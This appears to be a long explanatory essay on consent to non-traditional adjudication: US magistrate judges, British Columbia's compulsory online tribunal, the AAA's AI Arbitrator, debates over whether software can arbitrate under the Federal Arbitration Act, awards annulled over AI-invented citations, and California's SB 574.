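e-Court was a private company, and it needed debtors' consent before it could rule on their debts. Public forums have started from consent too. In 1979 Congress allowed magistrate judges, a junior rank of federal judge, to try civil cases if every party agreed. In 2012 British Columbia created an online tribunal that people could use by agreement. Magistrate judges still need consent, although some courts now treat silence as consent. The Canadian tribunal became compulsory for most small claims on the day it began to take them.

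### A judge the parties may refuse

The president nominates federal district judges and the Senate confirms them. They serve for life, which protects them from pressure to rule a particular way. Magistrate judges have less protection because the district judges of each court appoint them for eight-year terms. They normally manage the early stages of a lawsuit and recommend rulings on the decisive questions. If a party objects to a recommendation, a district judge must consider the question anew. If all the parties consent, a magistrate judge can run the whole case, including a jury trial, and enter the judgment.

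Section 636(c) of Title 28 of the U.S. Code sets the terms of that consent. When someone files a suit, the court clerk tells the parties that a magistrate judge is available. The district judge or the magistrate judge may remind them later, but must add that they can refuse "without adverse substantive consequences". The parties answer the clerk, and under a federal rule of procedure neither judge may learn their answers unless all of them consented. A magistrate judge who later rules on disputes over evidence in the case should therefore not know which parties refused.

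The loser can appeal a magistrate judge's decision to the federal appeals court, just as they could appeal a district judge's. The appeals court can correct a magistrate judge who misreads a contract, but it could not do the same for Ruth if an arbitrator misread hers. A party who wants to withdraw consent must show "extraordinary circumstances".

These rules meet the three tests of consent better than any arbitration clause. The parties know what their dispute is, they can have a district judge in the same court instead, and they pay no fee for refusing. Congress originally went further to protect consent. A Senate committee wrote in 1979 that "no pressure, tacit or expressed" should push people to consent, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Roell v. Withrow* (2003) recounts. The original law barred judges from trying to persuade parties who had already answered the clerk. In 1990, when Congress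 had become less worried about coercion, it replaced that ban with permission to remind the parties of the option.

Consent cases more than tripled between 1990 and 2025, according to the U.S. Courts' *Table 4.12* (2025).

| Year | Consent cases that magistrate judges closed | Closed by a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 4,958 | 1,008 |
| 2000 | 11,481 | 1,300 |
| 2010 | 12,487 | 504 |
| 2020 | 16,581 | 166 |
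| 2025 | 17,364 | 175 |

Consent cases are still a small share of federal civil cases. People filed 303,563 civil cases in the federal district courts in fiscal 2025, according to CPR's *MDL Cases Soar*, or about 17 for every consent case that closed. About 39 per cent of the 2025 consent cases were appeals over Social Security benefits, which judges decide from written documents, according to the U.S. Courts' *Table M-7* (2025).

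Use also varies widely by district. Magistrate judges closed 627 consent cases in Maryland and 68 in the neighbouring eastern district of Virginia, according to the U.S. Courts' *Table M-5* (2025). Litigants' preferences are unlikely to differ that much across a state line, so how each court asks for consent probably matters more.

In Colorado, parties consented in about 14 per cent of cases in 2024, half the rate of a decade earlier. N. Reid Neureiter, the magistrate judge who compiled the figures, said that "nobody knows why". Colorado Politics' *Federal judge opens new front in effort to increase magistrate judge handling* (2026) reports that Judge S. Kato Crews, a former magistrate judge, responded by putting a notice in at least nine new cases from late December 2025, encouraging the parties to consider consenting. He told them that refusing would do them no harm, and that a magistrate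 judge could probably hold the trial sooner because district judges must put criminal trials first.

The second point is true, and it complicates the first. His colleague Charlotte Sweeney estimates that she spends 500 to 700 hours a year on criminal cases. Refusing consent doesn't move a case to the back of the queue, but the ordinary queue is long, so a plaintiff who needs the money soon is less free to insist on a district judge than one who can wait.

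Another Colorado judge, John Kane, does not think the parties' agreement settles the matter. He wrote in 2011 that a person may consent to use a building's stairs but "cannot 'consent' to the building's architecture". In his view, the Constitution gives these cases to life-tenured judges for everyone's benefit, so two litigants cannot waive that requirement for their own convenience.

### When silence counts as consent

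Jon Withrow, a Texas prisoner, sued three members of the prison's medical staff for ignoring his medical needs. He and one of the defendants agreed in writing to have a magistrate judge hear the case. The lawyer for the other two, Joseph Roell and Petra Garibay, came from the state attorney general's office and never said whether they agreed. The case went to a jury in front of the magistrate judge anyway, and Withrow lost. The appeals court then asked, on its own initiative, whether everyone had consented, and set the judgment aside because Roell and Garibay had not.

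The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Roell* by five votes to four. Justice David Souter held that a court may infer consent when a party knows that it can refuse and still takes part in the trial. Otherwise a party could say nothing, wait for the verdict and object only if it lost. Souter expected such cases to be "the exception, not the rule", because courts still had to ask for written consent in advance.

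Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that judges would now have to search the record for signs of what each party had known. He added that Withrow had not manipulated anything. The State of Texas, a repeat player with its own lawyers, had failed to return its form.

Souter's argument is convincing about Roell and Garibay, whose lawyer heard the magistrate judge refer to their consent at least three times and kept quiet. It is less convincing as a basis for what some courts did next. The federal court in western Washington had treated an unreturned form as a refusal. In June 2017 its judges reversed this by general order, "to increase the percentage of consent cases". The court began assigning some new cases to a magistrate judge from the start, and it treated anyone who did not return a form declining by a set date as having consented. The federal court in Alaska gave the same goal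 for its new procedures in *Consent to Magistrate Judge in Social Security Litigation*.

Victor Washington was suing over disability benefits without a lawyer when he received the western Washington form in 2021. He did not return it. The government admitted the agency had made a mistake. Washington wanted the benefits at once, but the magistrate judge sent the claim back for a new hearing. Washington then said he had expected the magistrate judge only to make a recommendation, which a district judge would review.

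In *Washington v. Kijakazi* (2023), three Ninth Circuit judges held that Washington had consented to a magistrate judge deciding his case by not returning a clear form and continuing with the case. Judge William Fletcher, who later wrote the Ticketmaster opinion, agreed but thought the form was clear only to lawyers. He suggested adding that no district judge would "supervise or review" the magistrate judge's work. Washington probably lost little in practice, because the district court's chief judge reviewed the merits after he complained and reached the same result. But others in his position have no right to that review.

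The Central District of California, which covers Los Angeles and is the largest federal district court, relied on this ruling when it adopted a similar system, according to the Daily Journal's *Opt-out system for magistrate judge assignments to start in Central District* (2024). Since December 2024, it has sent a share of new civil cases straight to magistrate judges. Parties generally have 14 days to decline, and one refusal is enough to move the case. According to the court's *Direct Assignment of Civil Cases to Magistrate Judges*, the form for declining stays off the public docket, and a refused case goes to a district judge and a different magistrate judge.

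Before the change, parties consented in 6 to 7 per cent of cases. A year later, 43 per cent of the cases assigned this way had stayed with the magistrate judge, the court's chief magistrate judge told the Daily Journal (*Magistrate judge assignment program gains strong support from civil litigants*, 2025). If each case has two sides that decide independently, about one side in four signed up when asked under the old system, and about two in three stayed under the new one, when silence was enough. The programme excludes urgent requests, so the two groups of cases are not identical, but the change of default surely accounts for most of the increase.

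The same figures are more encouraging in one respect: at least one party refused in 57 per cent of the cases, whereas hardly any Uber drivers or Discover cardholders opted out of arbitration. Most parties in federal civil suits have lawyers, their dispute already exists when they choose, and the form takes minutes. Michael Kibler, a Los Angeles lawyer, said he would opt out if he liked the district judge assigned to his case. An opt-out can evidently offer a real choice to people who know what they are choosing between, but Victor Washington, who received much the same form, had nobody to explain it to him.

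Courts can assign cases to magistrate judges before the parties respond, without treating silence as consent. The Federal Bar Association (2014) reported that Arizona's federal court sent a quarter of its general civil cases directly to magistrate judges and gave the parties a consent form afterwards. Marutollo (2026) writes in *The Eastern District of New York's Direct Assignment Program* that more than 40 districts now assign cases directly in some way. In the Eastern District, where Marutollo is a magistrate judge, a case moves to a district judge unless every party files written consent within seven days of the first case management conference. But the magistrate judge may still handle the preliminary stages after a party refuses, and if there are only two parties, may be able to guess which one refused.

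### From voluntary to compulsory in British Columbia

British Columbia first planned a voluntary service. The B.C. Legislative Assembly's *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act* (2012) provided for an online Civil Resolution Tribunal to settle small claims and disputes in strata buildings, as condominiums are called there. Canadian Lawyer's *B.C. unveils plans for swift online dispute resolution* reported that the government promised a result in 60 days, compared with 12 to 18 months in Small Claims Court, and lower legal and travel costs.

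Both sides had to agree to use the tribunal, but Slaw's *B.C. to Have Official Online Dispute Resolution* describes one exception. The government could require a strata corporation, the body through which owners run their building, to take part in certain disputes, though the exception did not apply to individual owners. Owners in a dispute with their corporation could otherwise go only to the provincial Supreme Court, which was too expensive for an argument about a parking space.

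The government changed its mind before the tribunal opened. In March 2015 Suzanne Anton, the justice minister, introduced a bill to make it the main route for most strata disputes and many small claims. Her official reasons, in the Government of B.C.'s *New dispute resolution process promotes collaboration, increases efficiency* (2015), were speed, cost and access from home at any hour. RSI, an American non-profit that studies court-connected mediation, said more specifically that the aim was to avoid the low take-up common in voluntary schemes. Estreicher had seen the same problem in employment disputes, where one side often gains by refusing to arbitrate.

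In *Civil Resolution Tribunal and Access to Justice*, the Canadian Bar Association's British Columbia branch supported a separate process for strata disputes but objected to a "complete switch from voluntary to mandatory" for small claims, combined with limits on using a lawyer.

The bill's opponents could question the minister in public, and the B.C. Legislative Assembly's *Debates of the Legislative Assembly* (2015) records an hour of questioning on 21 April. Leonard Krog, an opposition member, asked what would stop a skilled negotiator from pushing someone without a lawyer into a bad settlement. Anton replied that trained case managers would help when one side was stronger. Krog asked why nobody could use the tribunal to claim against the provincial government, the opponent with the greatest advantage. Anton said the aim was to keep the process simple at first. She also confirmed that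 the government could remove types of claim by regulation but would need new legislation to add any.

The Campbell River Mirror's *Small claims, strata disputes to go to online tribunal* reported that Anton had said the tribunal would start as a voluntary option, and that people who wanted to go straight to court would later pay a deposit. Small claims never had a voluntary stage. In March 2017 the government announced that the tribunal would be compulsory for most claims up to $5,000, half the amount Anton had mentioned as an example, and that the Provincial Court's limit would rise from $25,000 to $35,000. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Changes coming to Civil Resolution Tribunal and Small Claims Court* (2017) explains that moving the smaller claims to the tribunal was meant to free the court's time for the larger ones.

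From 1 June 2017 the rule covered claims for debt or damages and disputes over personal property, according to Mondaq's *Changes To The British Columbia Small Claims Act*. The Act excludes libel, slander and malicious prosecution. If Ruth lived in Vancouver, she would take her $240 roaming charge to the tribunal, and the phone company could not insist on going to court. The two sides would first negotiate online, then with a case manager's help. If they did not settle, a tribunal member would decide, usually from written evidence.

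Either side can ask the province's Supreme Court for judicial review. A judge then checks whether the tribunal stayed within its powers and decided properly, but does not normally rehear the case. According to Wikipedia's *Civil Resolution Tribunal*, a winner can enforce the tribunal's order through the courts.

### The fight over accident claims

The province made its largest extension of the tribunal's powers in 2019, when a new law let it decide many claims for car accident injuries. Only the tribunal could decide whether an injury was "minor". If it was, the law presumed that the damages were below $50,000, ten times the limit for small claims, and the tribunal would normally decide fault and damages. The Supreme Court had to dismiss or pause a lawsuit over such a claim unless "the interests of justice and fairness" required otherwise, according to Law360 Canada's *Constitutional Validity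 of Legislation*.

The province's trial lawyers and several injured people sued. They relied on section 96 of Canada's 1867 constitution, which courts have read as protecting the core powers of the superior courts from provincial legislatures. On 2 March 2021 Chief Justice Christopher Hinkson agreed and struck the scheme down (The Georgia Straight's *B.C. Supreme Court chief justice strikes down law referring minor auto-injury claims*). A divided Court of Appeal restored it on 12 May 2022. Chief Justice Robert Bauman reasoned that several kinds of court heard personal injury cases when Canada was founded, so these cases had never belonged to the superior courts alone (Castanet's *Moving some ICBC matters to tribunal acceptable top court rules*).

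The scheme's limits also helped its defenders, because judges could review the tribunal's rulings on fault and damages almost as closely as on an ordinary appeal (BC Injury Law's *BC Court Of Appeal Splits on Civil Resolution Tribunal Constitutionality*). The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal in December 2022 (*Trial Lawyers Association of British Columbia v. Attorney General of British Columbia*). Nobody in this litigation challenged the $5,000 rule for small claims.

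The lawyers had an income to protect, much like the Dutch judges whom e-Court accused, but their concern about independence was valid. The provincial government appoints the tribunal's members, and a public corporation, ICBC, insures the province's drivers. A finding that an injury is minor saves ICBC money. The bar on claims against the government does not remove this conflict because, as Anton had told Krog, it did not extend to public corporations.

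### Compulsion by vote and compulsion by contract

A customer in Vancouver with a small claim formally has less choice than an American with an arbitration clause, who could at least have refused to buy the phone. But the phone company in Vancouver also cannot choose the tribunal, rewrite its rules before the next wave of claims, or switch to another if too many customers win. In the US, by contrast, DoorDash and Live Nation both switched arbitration providers when they faced the prospect of mass claims.

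The province also had to specify by statute which claims the tribunal would take, and the tribunal's powers grew only when legislators voted to expand them. A company, by contrast, can extend its arbitration clause from a streaming subscription to a restaurant meal by using broader wording.

American companies can fairly say that their clauses have a legislature's backing too, since Congress passed the FAA and later cancelled the Bureau's rule. But Congress never decided that phone customers or warehouse workers should lose access to the courts. Each company decides whom to bind and for which claims.

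A legislative vote does not guarantee a fair tribunal. British Columbia's legislators exempted their own government from claims in its tribunal, and few voters are likely to choose a party for its policy on $5,000 disputes. The American magistrate system shows that a public body can also weaken consent without such a vote. Congress still requires consent, but judges changed what counts as consent through general orders whose stated purpose was to obtain more of it.

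Compulsion also removes a source of information about quality. When consent in Colorado fell by half, judges began to ask why. British Columbia's tribunal cannot learn this way, so its staff survey participants each month. The August edition of the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2026) had 28 responses, and the April edition had 56. Both reported that satisfaction "remains strong in most areas". In August, people praised the telephone support and being able to do everything from home. In both months, staff said they were working on delays caused by a high volume of claims. The samples are too small, and drawn only from people who chose to reply, to establish whether most users are content. The tribunal surveys people who have gone through its process, so the results also provide little information about anyone who decided that a claim was not worth starting.

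## AI arbitrators and the law that would enforce them

British Columbia needed a statute to make its tribunal compulsory, but an American arbitration provider can introduce software with only a set of rules and parties who accept them. On 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched the AI Arbitrator, a program that analyses the documents in a dispute and drafts an award for a human arbitrator to review. The AAA trained the program on its own construction awards. At first the program accepted only construction disputes between two parties who wanted a decision on documents, without a hearing. It has since added commercial disputes of the same kind.

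The American Arbitration Association described participation in its AI arbitrator as "voluntary and fully opt-in" in its launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It also said that it would extend the service to other industries, other kinds of case and larger claims.

### From filing to award

Suppose a tiling firm claims that a building contractor owes it $40,000, and their contract sends disputes to the American Arbitration Association (AAA). The tiler may ask for the AAA's AI process, which runs under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in the version that took effect on 18 February. The tiler files online, agrees to the process and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The contractor then has 10 business days from the filing to agree. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the $2,500 and moves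 the case to its ordinary procedure. If the contractor does nothing, the timetable for the AI process never starts, so silence has the effect of a refusal.

Users of the website must also tick a box to accept the American Arbitration Association's *Digital Dispute Resolution Center™ — Additional Terms of Use* (2025). These terms explain what the software does, warn that its output may be wrong or biased, and state that the association does not monitor it in real time. Anyone who prefers the ordinary procedure can log out and file that way instead.

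The AAA's process does well on the three tests of consent. The tiler and the contractor know what their dispute is about and that software will draft the award, they can choose another procedure, and they can refuse without penalty. The other procedure is still arbitration, because their contract had already ruled out court. Consent is weaker for the website terms, which the AAA can change by posting new ones, and it treats continued use as acceptance.

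Once the contractor agrees, the tiler has 10 business days to submit its arguments and evidence, the contractor has 10 to answer, and the tiler has 10 to reply. The program summarises the claims, exhibits and legal sources, and the parties can correct its mistakes. It then writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, which both sides can also comment on. They see nothing more until the award arrives. According to the American Arbitration Association's web page on the service, *AI Arbitrator*, the program then analyses the key issues and drafts an award, but only the human arbitrator sees that work.

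The program also picks the arbitrator from the AAA's national roster. If either side objects on grounds such as bias, the AAA removes that person and the program picks another. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and must normally issue the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. At e-Court, by contrast, arbitrators made only random checks of the automated awards issued in their names. After issuing an award, the AAA arbitrator can correct typing or arithmetic errors but cannot reconsider the decision.

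The tiler cannot withdraw from the process on its own, even if the program keeps misdescribing its invoices. The AAA removes a case from the platform only if both sides agree, the case involves more than two parties, or the AAA decides the case is unsuitable. A contractor that likes the summaries has no reason to agree to removal. The rules let two firms limit this risk by agreeing at the start that the award will be advisory.

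### Savings announced before the first award

The AAA claims on its web page that the service cuts costs by 35 to 45 per cent and reaches a result 20 to 25 per cent faster, and presents such figures as early results in construction cases. But it had already published almost the same figures in a product sheet dated 8 October 2025 (American Arbitration Association (2025)), nearly four weeks before the launch. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the service had still not issued its first award as of March 2026, so the early figures did not come from decided cases.

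They may come from tests. The AAA's chief technology officer, Diana Didia, told a United Nations meeting on trade law in February 2026 that the AAA had evaluated the program against completed cases before the launch. Her slides, the American Arbitration Association's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), add that the standard was parity with human arbitrators, "not theoretical perfection". A test on old files can show whether the program reaches the result a human reached, but not how long real opponents will take to answer each other.

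The AAA told Bloomberg that the AI Arbitrator could shorten a case from 60–75 days to 30–45 days (Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026)). That is a cut of 40 to 50 per cent, about twice the saving given on the AAA's web page. The rules allow a much slower case. If the tiler and the contractor use all the time they are allowed, the contractor takes 10 business days to agree, the three submissions take 30 more, and the arbitrator has five to issue the award. That makes nine weeks, not counting the time for comments on the summaries, so a case can finish in 30 days only if both sides hurry.

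By December 2026 the AAA's page listed several prizes the product had won but did not give the number of cases or awards. Quinn Emanuel attributes the slow start partly to the need for both sides to agree. A contractor that owes $40,000 rarely wants a quick ruling. The obvious way for the AAA to get many more cases is for parties to agree to use the product before a dispute arises.

### Agreeing in advance

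Under Quinn Emanuel's reading of the rules, a contract could name the AI Arbitrator years before a dispute. In *The AI Arbitrator*, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke expects companies to begin redrafting their arbitration clauses.

The rules do not make clear how far such a clause would bind anyone. Rule 2 treats parties who agree to use the AI Arbitrator as having agreed to the rules, but does not specify when they must agree. Rule 4 gives the respondent 10 business days after filing to agree, and sends the case to the ordinary procedure if the respondent declines. The contractor could therefore argue that it may still refuse. The tiler could reply that the contractor already agreed by signing the clause, and ask a court to enforce it as written.

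Under Rule 1, only the AAA can interpret its rules, and Rule 2 applies whichever version is in force on the day of filing. The right to refuse at the time of the dispute therefore depends on the AAA, which can reinterpret or remove it. Didia's slides list the ability to "enable, limit, or decline AI features" as part of party choice, and also raise the possibility of AI as a formal member of the tribunal, under strict governance.

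The tiler and the contractor need not worry about this, because each can read a clause and bargain over it. But the AAA told Bloomberg that it expected the tool to reach consumer and employment disputes eventually. If Ruth's phone company wrote the AI Arbitrator into its standard terms, she could avoid it only by giving up the phone, unless the AAA kept the 10-day right to refuse and applied it to her. The AAA's consumer protocol would not help her, because it gives customers no right to reject a clause.

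The fee would have to fall too, since nobody would pay $2,500 to recover $240. A cheaper version would suit companies that face mass claims. Horton points out that software can decide thousands of cases at once, without thousands of arbitrators to pay. Many mass filings also ask whether drivers or couriers were really employees, and legal prediction programs already answered that question well when he wrote in 2024.

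### Must an arbitrator be a person?

A company could go further and name software as the only arbitrator. The founders of Arbitrus.ai, an American start-up, promote private adjudication by AI. Whether American courts would enforce the software's rulings depends on the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA), which covers agreements to settle disputes "by arbitration" but does not define the term.

Horton looked up "arbitration" in dictionaries of the time. A 1910 edition of Black's Law Dictionary described it as a decision by "one or more unofficial persons", and the other legal and general dictionaries he consulted also referred to persons. Other parts of the Act fit that reading. Section 5, on replacing an arbitrator, uses the words "he or they". In 2022 a federal appeals court relied on similar pronouns in the Patent Act when it ruled that an AI system cannot be an inventor. Section 10 lets a court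 cancel an award for "partiality or corruption in the arbitrators", and Horton thinks a machine is capable of neither.

Horton argues that a program is not an arbitrator in the 1925 sense of the word. His argument does not rule out applying a 1925 statute to later inventions. Judges have long accepted that a 1930 law about motor cars would apply to a Volkswagen, even if nobody had heard of one when the legislature voted, because a Volkswagen is a motor car in the 1930 sense.

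His point about corruption is the weakest. A provider could tune its program to favour the businesses that pay it, and most people would call the result partial and the provider corrupt. A judge would still have to decide whether that counts as partiality "in the arbitrators". The difficulty of applying that phrase to a program suggests the drafters had people in mind, but it does not prove they excluded everything else.

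In The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law (2026), David Evans reaches the same conclusion as Horton. He answers the objection that people should be free to choose a program by citing *Hall Street v. Mattel*, which bars parties from adding to the Act's grounds for cancelling an award. Evans reasons that they therefore cannot stretch the meaning of "arbitrator" either. The analogy is imperfect, because the Act lists those grounds but does not list who may be an arbitrator. Evans also argues that current software only imitates judgment. That may stop being true as software improves, but his reading of the statute does not depend on it. If "arbitrator" meant a human being in 1925, no program qualifies, however good it is.

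Evans also raises a constitutional concern, because a court that confirms an award puts the state's power behind it. If nobody can explain how a program reached its ruling, and the usual grounds for cancelling an award do not fit a program, the judge would have almost no way to check the decision before enforcing it. However, courts already confirm unexplained awards by human arbitrators.

On the other side, *Stranger Disputes* (Szalai, 2024) concludes from the Act's text, history and policy that a clause naming an AI arbitrator, and the resulting award, should be binding. It reasons that the merchants who wrote the Act wanted quick and cheap rulings by whatever method they chose, which can include software. *Don't Kill the Baby! The Case for AI in Arbitration* (Broyde and Mei, 2024) also argues that the Act lets parties appoint a program by contract, and that the question of whether AI is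 a "person" is a distraction. Broyde and Mei see arbitration as a good place to try AI because parties can set their own standard of fairness, and they call for studies comparing AI and human arbitrators.

Their argument about freedom depends on who is choosing. They write that outsiders have no grounds to interfere when "informed, reasonable, and sensible adults" pick a program to settle a dispute. That describes two firms negotiating a contract, but not the cardholders in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's survey, most of whom did not know they had agreed to arbitration.

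Szalai considers AI arbitrators unsuitable for consumer and workplace disputes, even though he believes the Act would enforce their awards. But if he is right about the Act, judges would have trouble acting on his reservation, because it does not appear in the text, just as Piatt's assurance to Senator Walsh does not.

American courts have yet to rule on an award made by software alone. Horton and Evans make the stronger argument about the text, and the Supreme Court now tends to decide such questions on the text. In 2019, in *New Prime v. Oliveira*, it used old dictionaries to interpret another phrase in the Federal Arbitration Act. In *Concepcion*, it argued against class arbitration partly because Congress had not envisioned it in 1925, although Horton doubts that judges would extend that remark to software. But for four decades the Court has also read the Act to favour enforcement. Amy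 Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg that the Act's drafters were certainly not thinking of robots, but also that the Act requires courts to enforce agreements as written.

Whether the Act covers software matters a great deal to Ruth. If it does, a state law against such clauses would be "dead on arrival", in Horton's phrase. Some judges also read the Supreme Court as forbidding them to strike down a clause as unfair if it makes arbitration faster or determines who decides, though Horton calls this a minority view. If the Act does not cover software, each state can allow AI arbitrators, ban them or set conditions. Horton prefers leaving the choice to the states over a national ban like those in England, Scotland and France, which require human arbitrators, because a ban would also stop two equally powerful companies from choosing software.

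If Horton is right, a company that removed the human could also lose its class waiver. In states that dislike these waivers, they are enforceable only because the FAA protects them, and Ticketmaster lost that protection in California by adopting New Era's group procedure. The same could happen to a phone company whose clause sends Ruth to a program. Cautious companies therefore have a strong reason to keep a human signing the award, whatever they think the human contributes.

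### What the reviewer has to do

Most lawyers accept that an arbitrator may use software. Evans cites a 2025 survey by Queen Mary University of London and the law firm White & Case in which 77 per cent of respondents considered it appropriate for arbitrators to use AI to calculate damages. Cases in which the software writes the first draft of the whole decision are harder.

Horton would let arbitrators use a program's draft as long as they did not treat it as conclusive. Horton borrows the rule from criminal sentencing, where Wisconsin's highest court lets judges consult a computer's estimate of the risk an offender poses, as long as the estimate does not determine the outcome.

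Under Evans's fuller test, a human must exercise real judgment over the substance of the award. The arbitrator must have the evidence, expertise and time to assess the program's reasoning, must be free to reject it, and must take personal responsibility for the result. A person who only looks for obvious errors fails, as does one whose employer discourages departures from the draft. Evans concludes that the AAA's service probably passes, because its arbitrators have relevant experience and can change anything.

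That judgment rests on how the AAA designed the service, and the design allows both careful and careless review. An arbitrator who opens the file finds the issues already framed and the award already written, and the parties cannot point out a flaw in a draft they never see. The most useful evidence would be how often arbitrators change the result, and by how much. The AAA should be able to find out, since Didia's slides describe continuing review of its arbitrators' edits. A rate close to zero could mean that the drafts are very good or that nobody reads them closely. Experiments in which arbitrators received some deliberately flawed drafts would show which explanation is right.

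The pressure to cut the cost of human review will be greatest in small claims. Suppose 5,000 couriers file similar claims, and arbitrators cost $300 an hour. Half an hour of human attention for each claim would cost $750,000, and five minutes would cost $125,000. The software costs little either way, so the company or the provider can save money mainly by shortening the human review. In a $40,000 construction dispute, by contrast, a few hours of an arbitrator's time would cost a small fraction of the amount at stake.

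Suppose Ruth's clause names the AI Arbitrator, a human signs the award, and she wants to argue in court that the arrangement is unfair. The FAA very probably applies, since a person issued the award. She could rely on ordinary contract law, as Ticketmaster's customers did. But most clauses in Horton's sample leave such objections to the arbitrator. Under such a clause, the AI Arbitrator might write the first draft of the ruling on whether Ruth has to accept it.

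### Two arbitrators accused of relying on AI

John LaPaglia lost an arbitration against the video game company Valve in January 2025. Michael Saydah, the single AAA arbitrator, issued a 29-page award 15 days after the last written arguments, a period that included the Christmas and New Year holidays. In April, LaPaglia asked a federal court in San Diego to cancel the award, alleging that Saydah had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI (LaPaglia, 2025, *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*). The case did not involve the AI Arbitrator, which did not yet exist.

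His evidence was circumstantial. According to *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, published by SVAMC, a Silicon Valley arbitration centre, he claimed that the award referred to matters outside the record, such as Chinese competition in gaming and cloud partnerships between Sony and Microsoft. He also said that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing in the past and wanting to finish before a trip. He argued in part that ChatGPT, when asked, had said the award was probably AI-generated. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), a post on a law professors' blog, called the claim "iffy" partly for that reason. Chatbots are bad at identifying who wrote a text, and human arbitrators can stray outside the record without using AI.

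In December 2025 the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, without reaching the question. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that a federal court can review an award only if it has an independent basis for jurisdiction, which the FAA does not supply. Under a 2022 Supreme Court decision, *Badgerow v. Walters*, the judge could not rely on any federal claim in the underlying dispute. The other basis, that the parties are from different states, requires more than $75,000 at stake, and LaPaglia's case fell short.

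Consumers who suspect that software decided their cases will usually be in the same position. Ruth's $240 is less than 1/300 of the minimum for that route to federal court. She would have to go to state court and show that the arbitrator exceeded his powers or was guilty of misconduct, without being able to see how he worked.

The losing side in a Canadian case had much better evidence that the arbitrator had relied on AI. A care provider claimed C$1,225,000 from a Quebec health authority for services between 2019 and 2022. The authority replied that the claim was too late because the contract allowed only 90 days to submit a dispute. After a half-day hearing, the sole arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, agreed and dismissed the claim on 8 August 2025. The claimants then found that none of his legal sources existed. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026)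 lists the nonexistent sources as an article attributed to a real professor, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award.

On 22 April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*. Mayer Brown believes this is the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. Justice Sheehan rejected the argument that the award violated public policy, since a mistake of law is not enough. But he accepted that the arbitrator had failed to follow the proper procedure, which requires arbitrators to deliberate in secret and to decide for themselves. He compared AI tools with law clerks, who may help a decision-maker but may not take over the reasoning. The false sources were the only legal authority for the award, and he thought letting it stand would undermine confidence in arbitration generally. He ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator within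 60 days.

Jeanniot gave a different account to Global Arbitration Review, a trade publication. He said that he wrote the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not check. If so, he was careless but made the decision himself, and the court's reasoning about delegation fits his conduct less well. Justice Sheehan inferred delegation from the text of the award, on the balance of probabilities and without expert evidence. *Québec*, a case note from Arbitration Matters, stresses that the use of AI was not in itself the reason for the annulment. The court said that an award could survive if the arbitrator's use of AI was minor.

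A losing party in the United States with the same evidence might do worse. Horton told Bloomberg that he doubted an invented citation alone would be enough to cancel an award, since courts generally do not examine an arbitrator's reasoning. American judges do, however, punish lawyers for invented citations. In March 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers after finding at least two dozen in their filings.

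Invented sources are also becoming a less reliable way to catch an arbitrator who relies too heavily on software. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could tell without them. If a program cites real cases correctly, its draft will contain no invented sources, even if the arbitrator signed it unread. As the tools improve, awards will contain fewer mistakes, which is good for the parties. But it will also be harder for parties to prove who made the decision, which matters to anyone whose contract promises a human arbitrator.

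### California's rule against delegation

California has tried to set a limit by statute. Senate Bill 574 (SB 574), by Senator Thomas Umberg, passed its final votes 75 to 0 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027. Much of it concerns lawyers who file AI-generated material without checking it. The final text, available from the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy as *SB 574* (2026), also contains two rules for arbitrators.

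The delegation rule bars arbitrators from handing over "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. The disclosure rule bars them from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment.

Law360 described an earlier version of SB 574 that also required arbitrators to avoid giving AI any task that "could influence procedural or substantive decisions". Another early version, in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)*, made arbitrators responsible for every aspect of an award, even if AI helped them. The legislature dropped both provisions, although GovBuddy's summary of the law still mentions the duty to take full responsibility.

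The Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* predicted that the bill, in a draft that already contained the delegation rule, would make the AAA's service "virtually unusable" in California. The AAA's rules give that prediction some support, because both parties, by choosing the process, consent to have the program "make a preliminary decision in the case", and that sounds very much like part of a decision-making process.

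The AAA can reasonably reply that its arbitrators delegate nothing, because the parties choose the software, the AAA runs it, and the arbitrator then decides the whole case with a draft in hand. A court could accept this, since the statute does not define "delegate". The statute also does not specify what happens to an award that breaks the rule, and it has no provision letting the parties waive it. If courts read the rule strictly, two building firms in Oakland that both want a quick AI-drafted award would have no clear way to agree to one.

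The disclosure rule could change the AAA's procedure more, even on a modest reading. The program drafts from the parties' documents, but it was trained on earlier construction awards that the parties have never seen. If a court treated anything the program drew from those awards as information outside the record, the arbitrator would have to disclose it and, where practical, invite comments. The simplest way to comply would be to show both sides the draft award, which the AAA now keeps from them.

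The FAA may override either rule. Horton told Bloomberg before the bill passed that a categorical ban on AI in arbitration would risk pre-emption unless the Supreme Court held that automated decisions fall outside the Act. California can answer that SB 574 does not cancel any agreement and regulates only how arbitrators behave, as state ethics rules have long done. It can also argue that the statute does not single out arbitration, since it bars lawyers from delegating the practice of law to AI. But AB 51, the state's ban on compulsory employment arbitration, did not cancel any agreements either, and the Ninth Circuit still struck it down. If a contract expressly names the AI Arbitrator, a company could argue that California is forbidding the procedure the parties chose.

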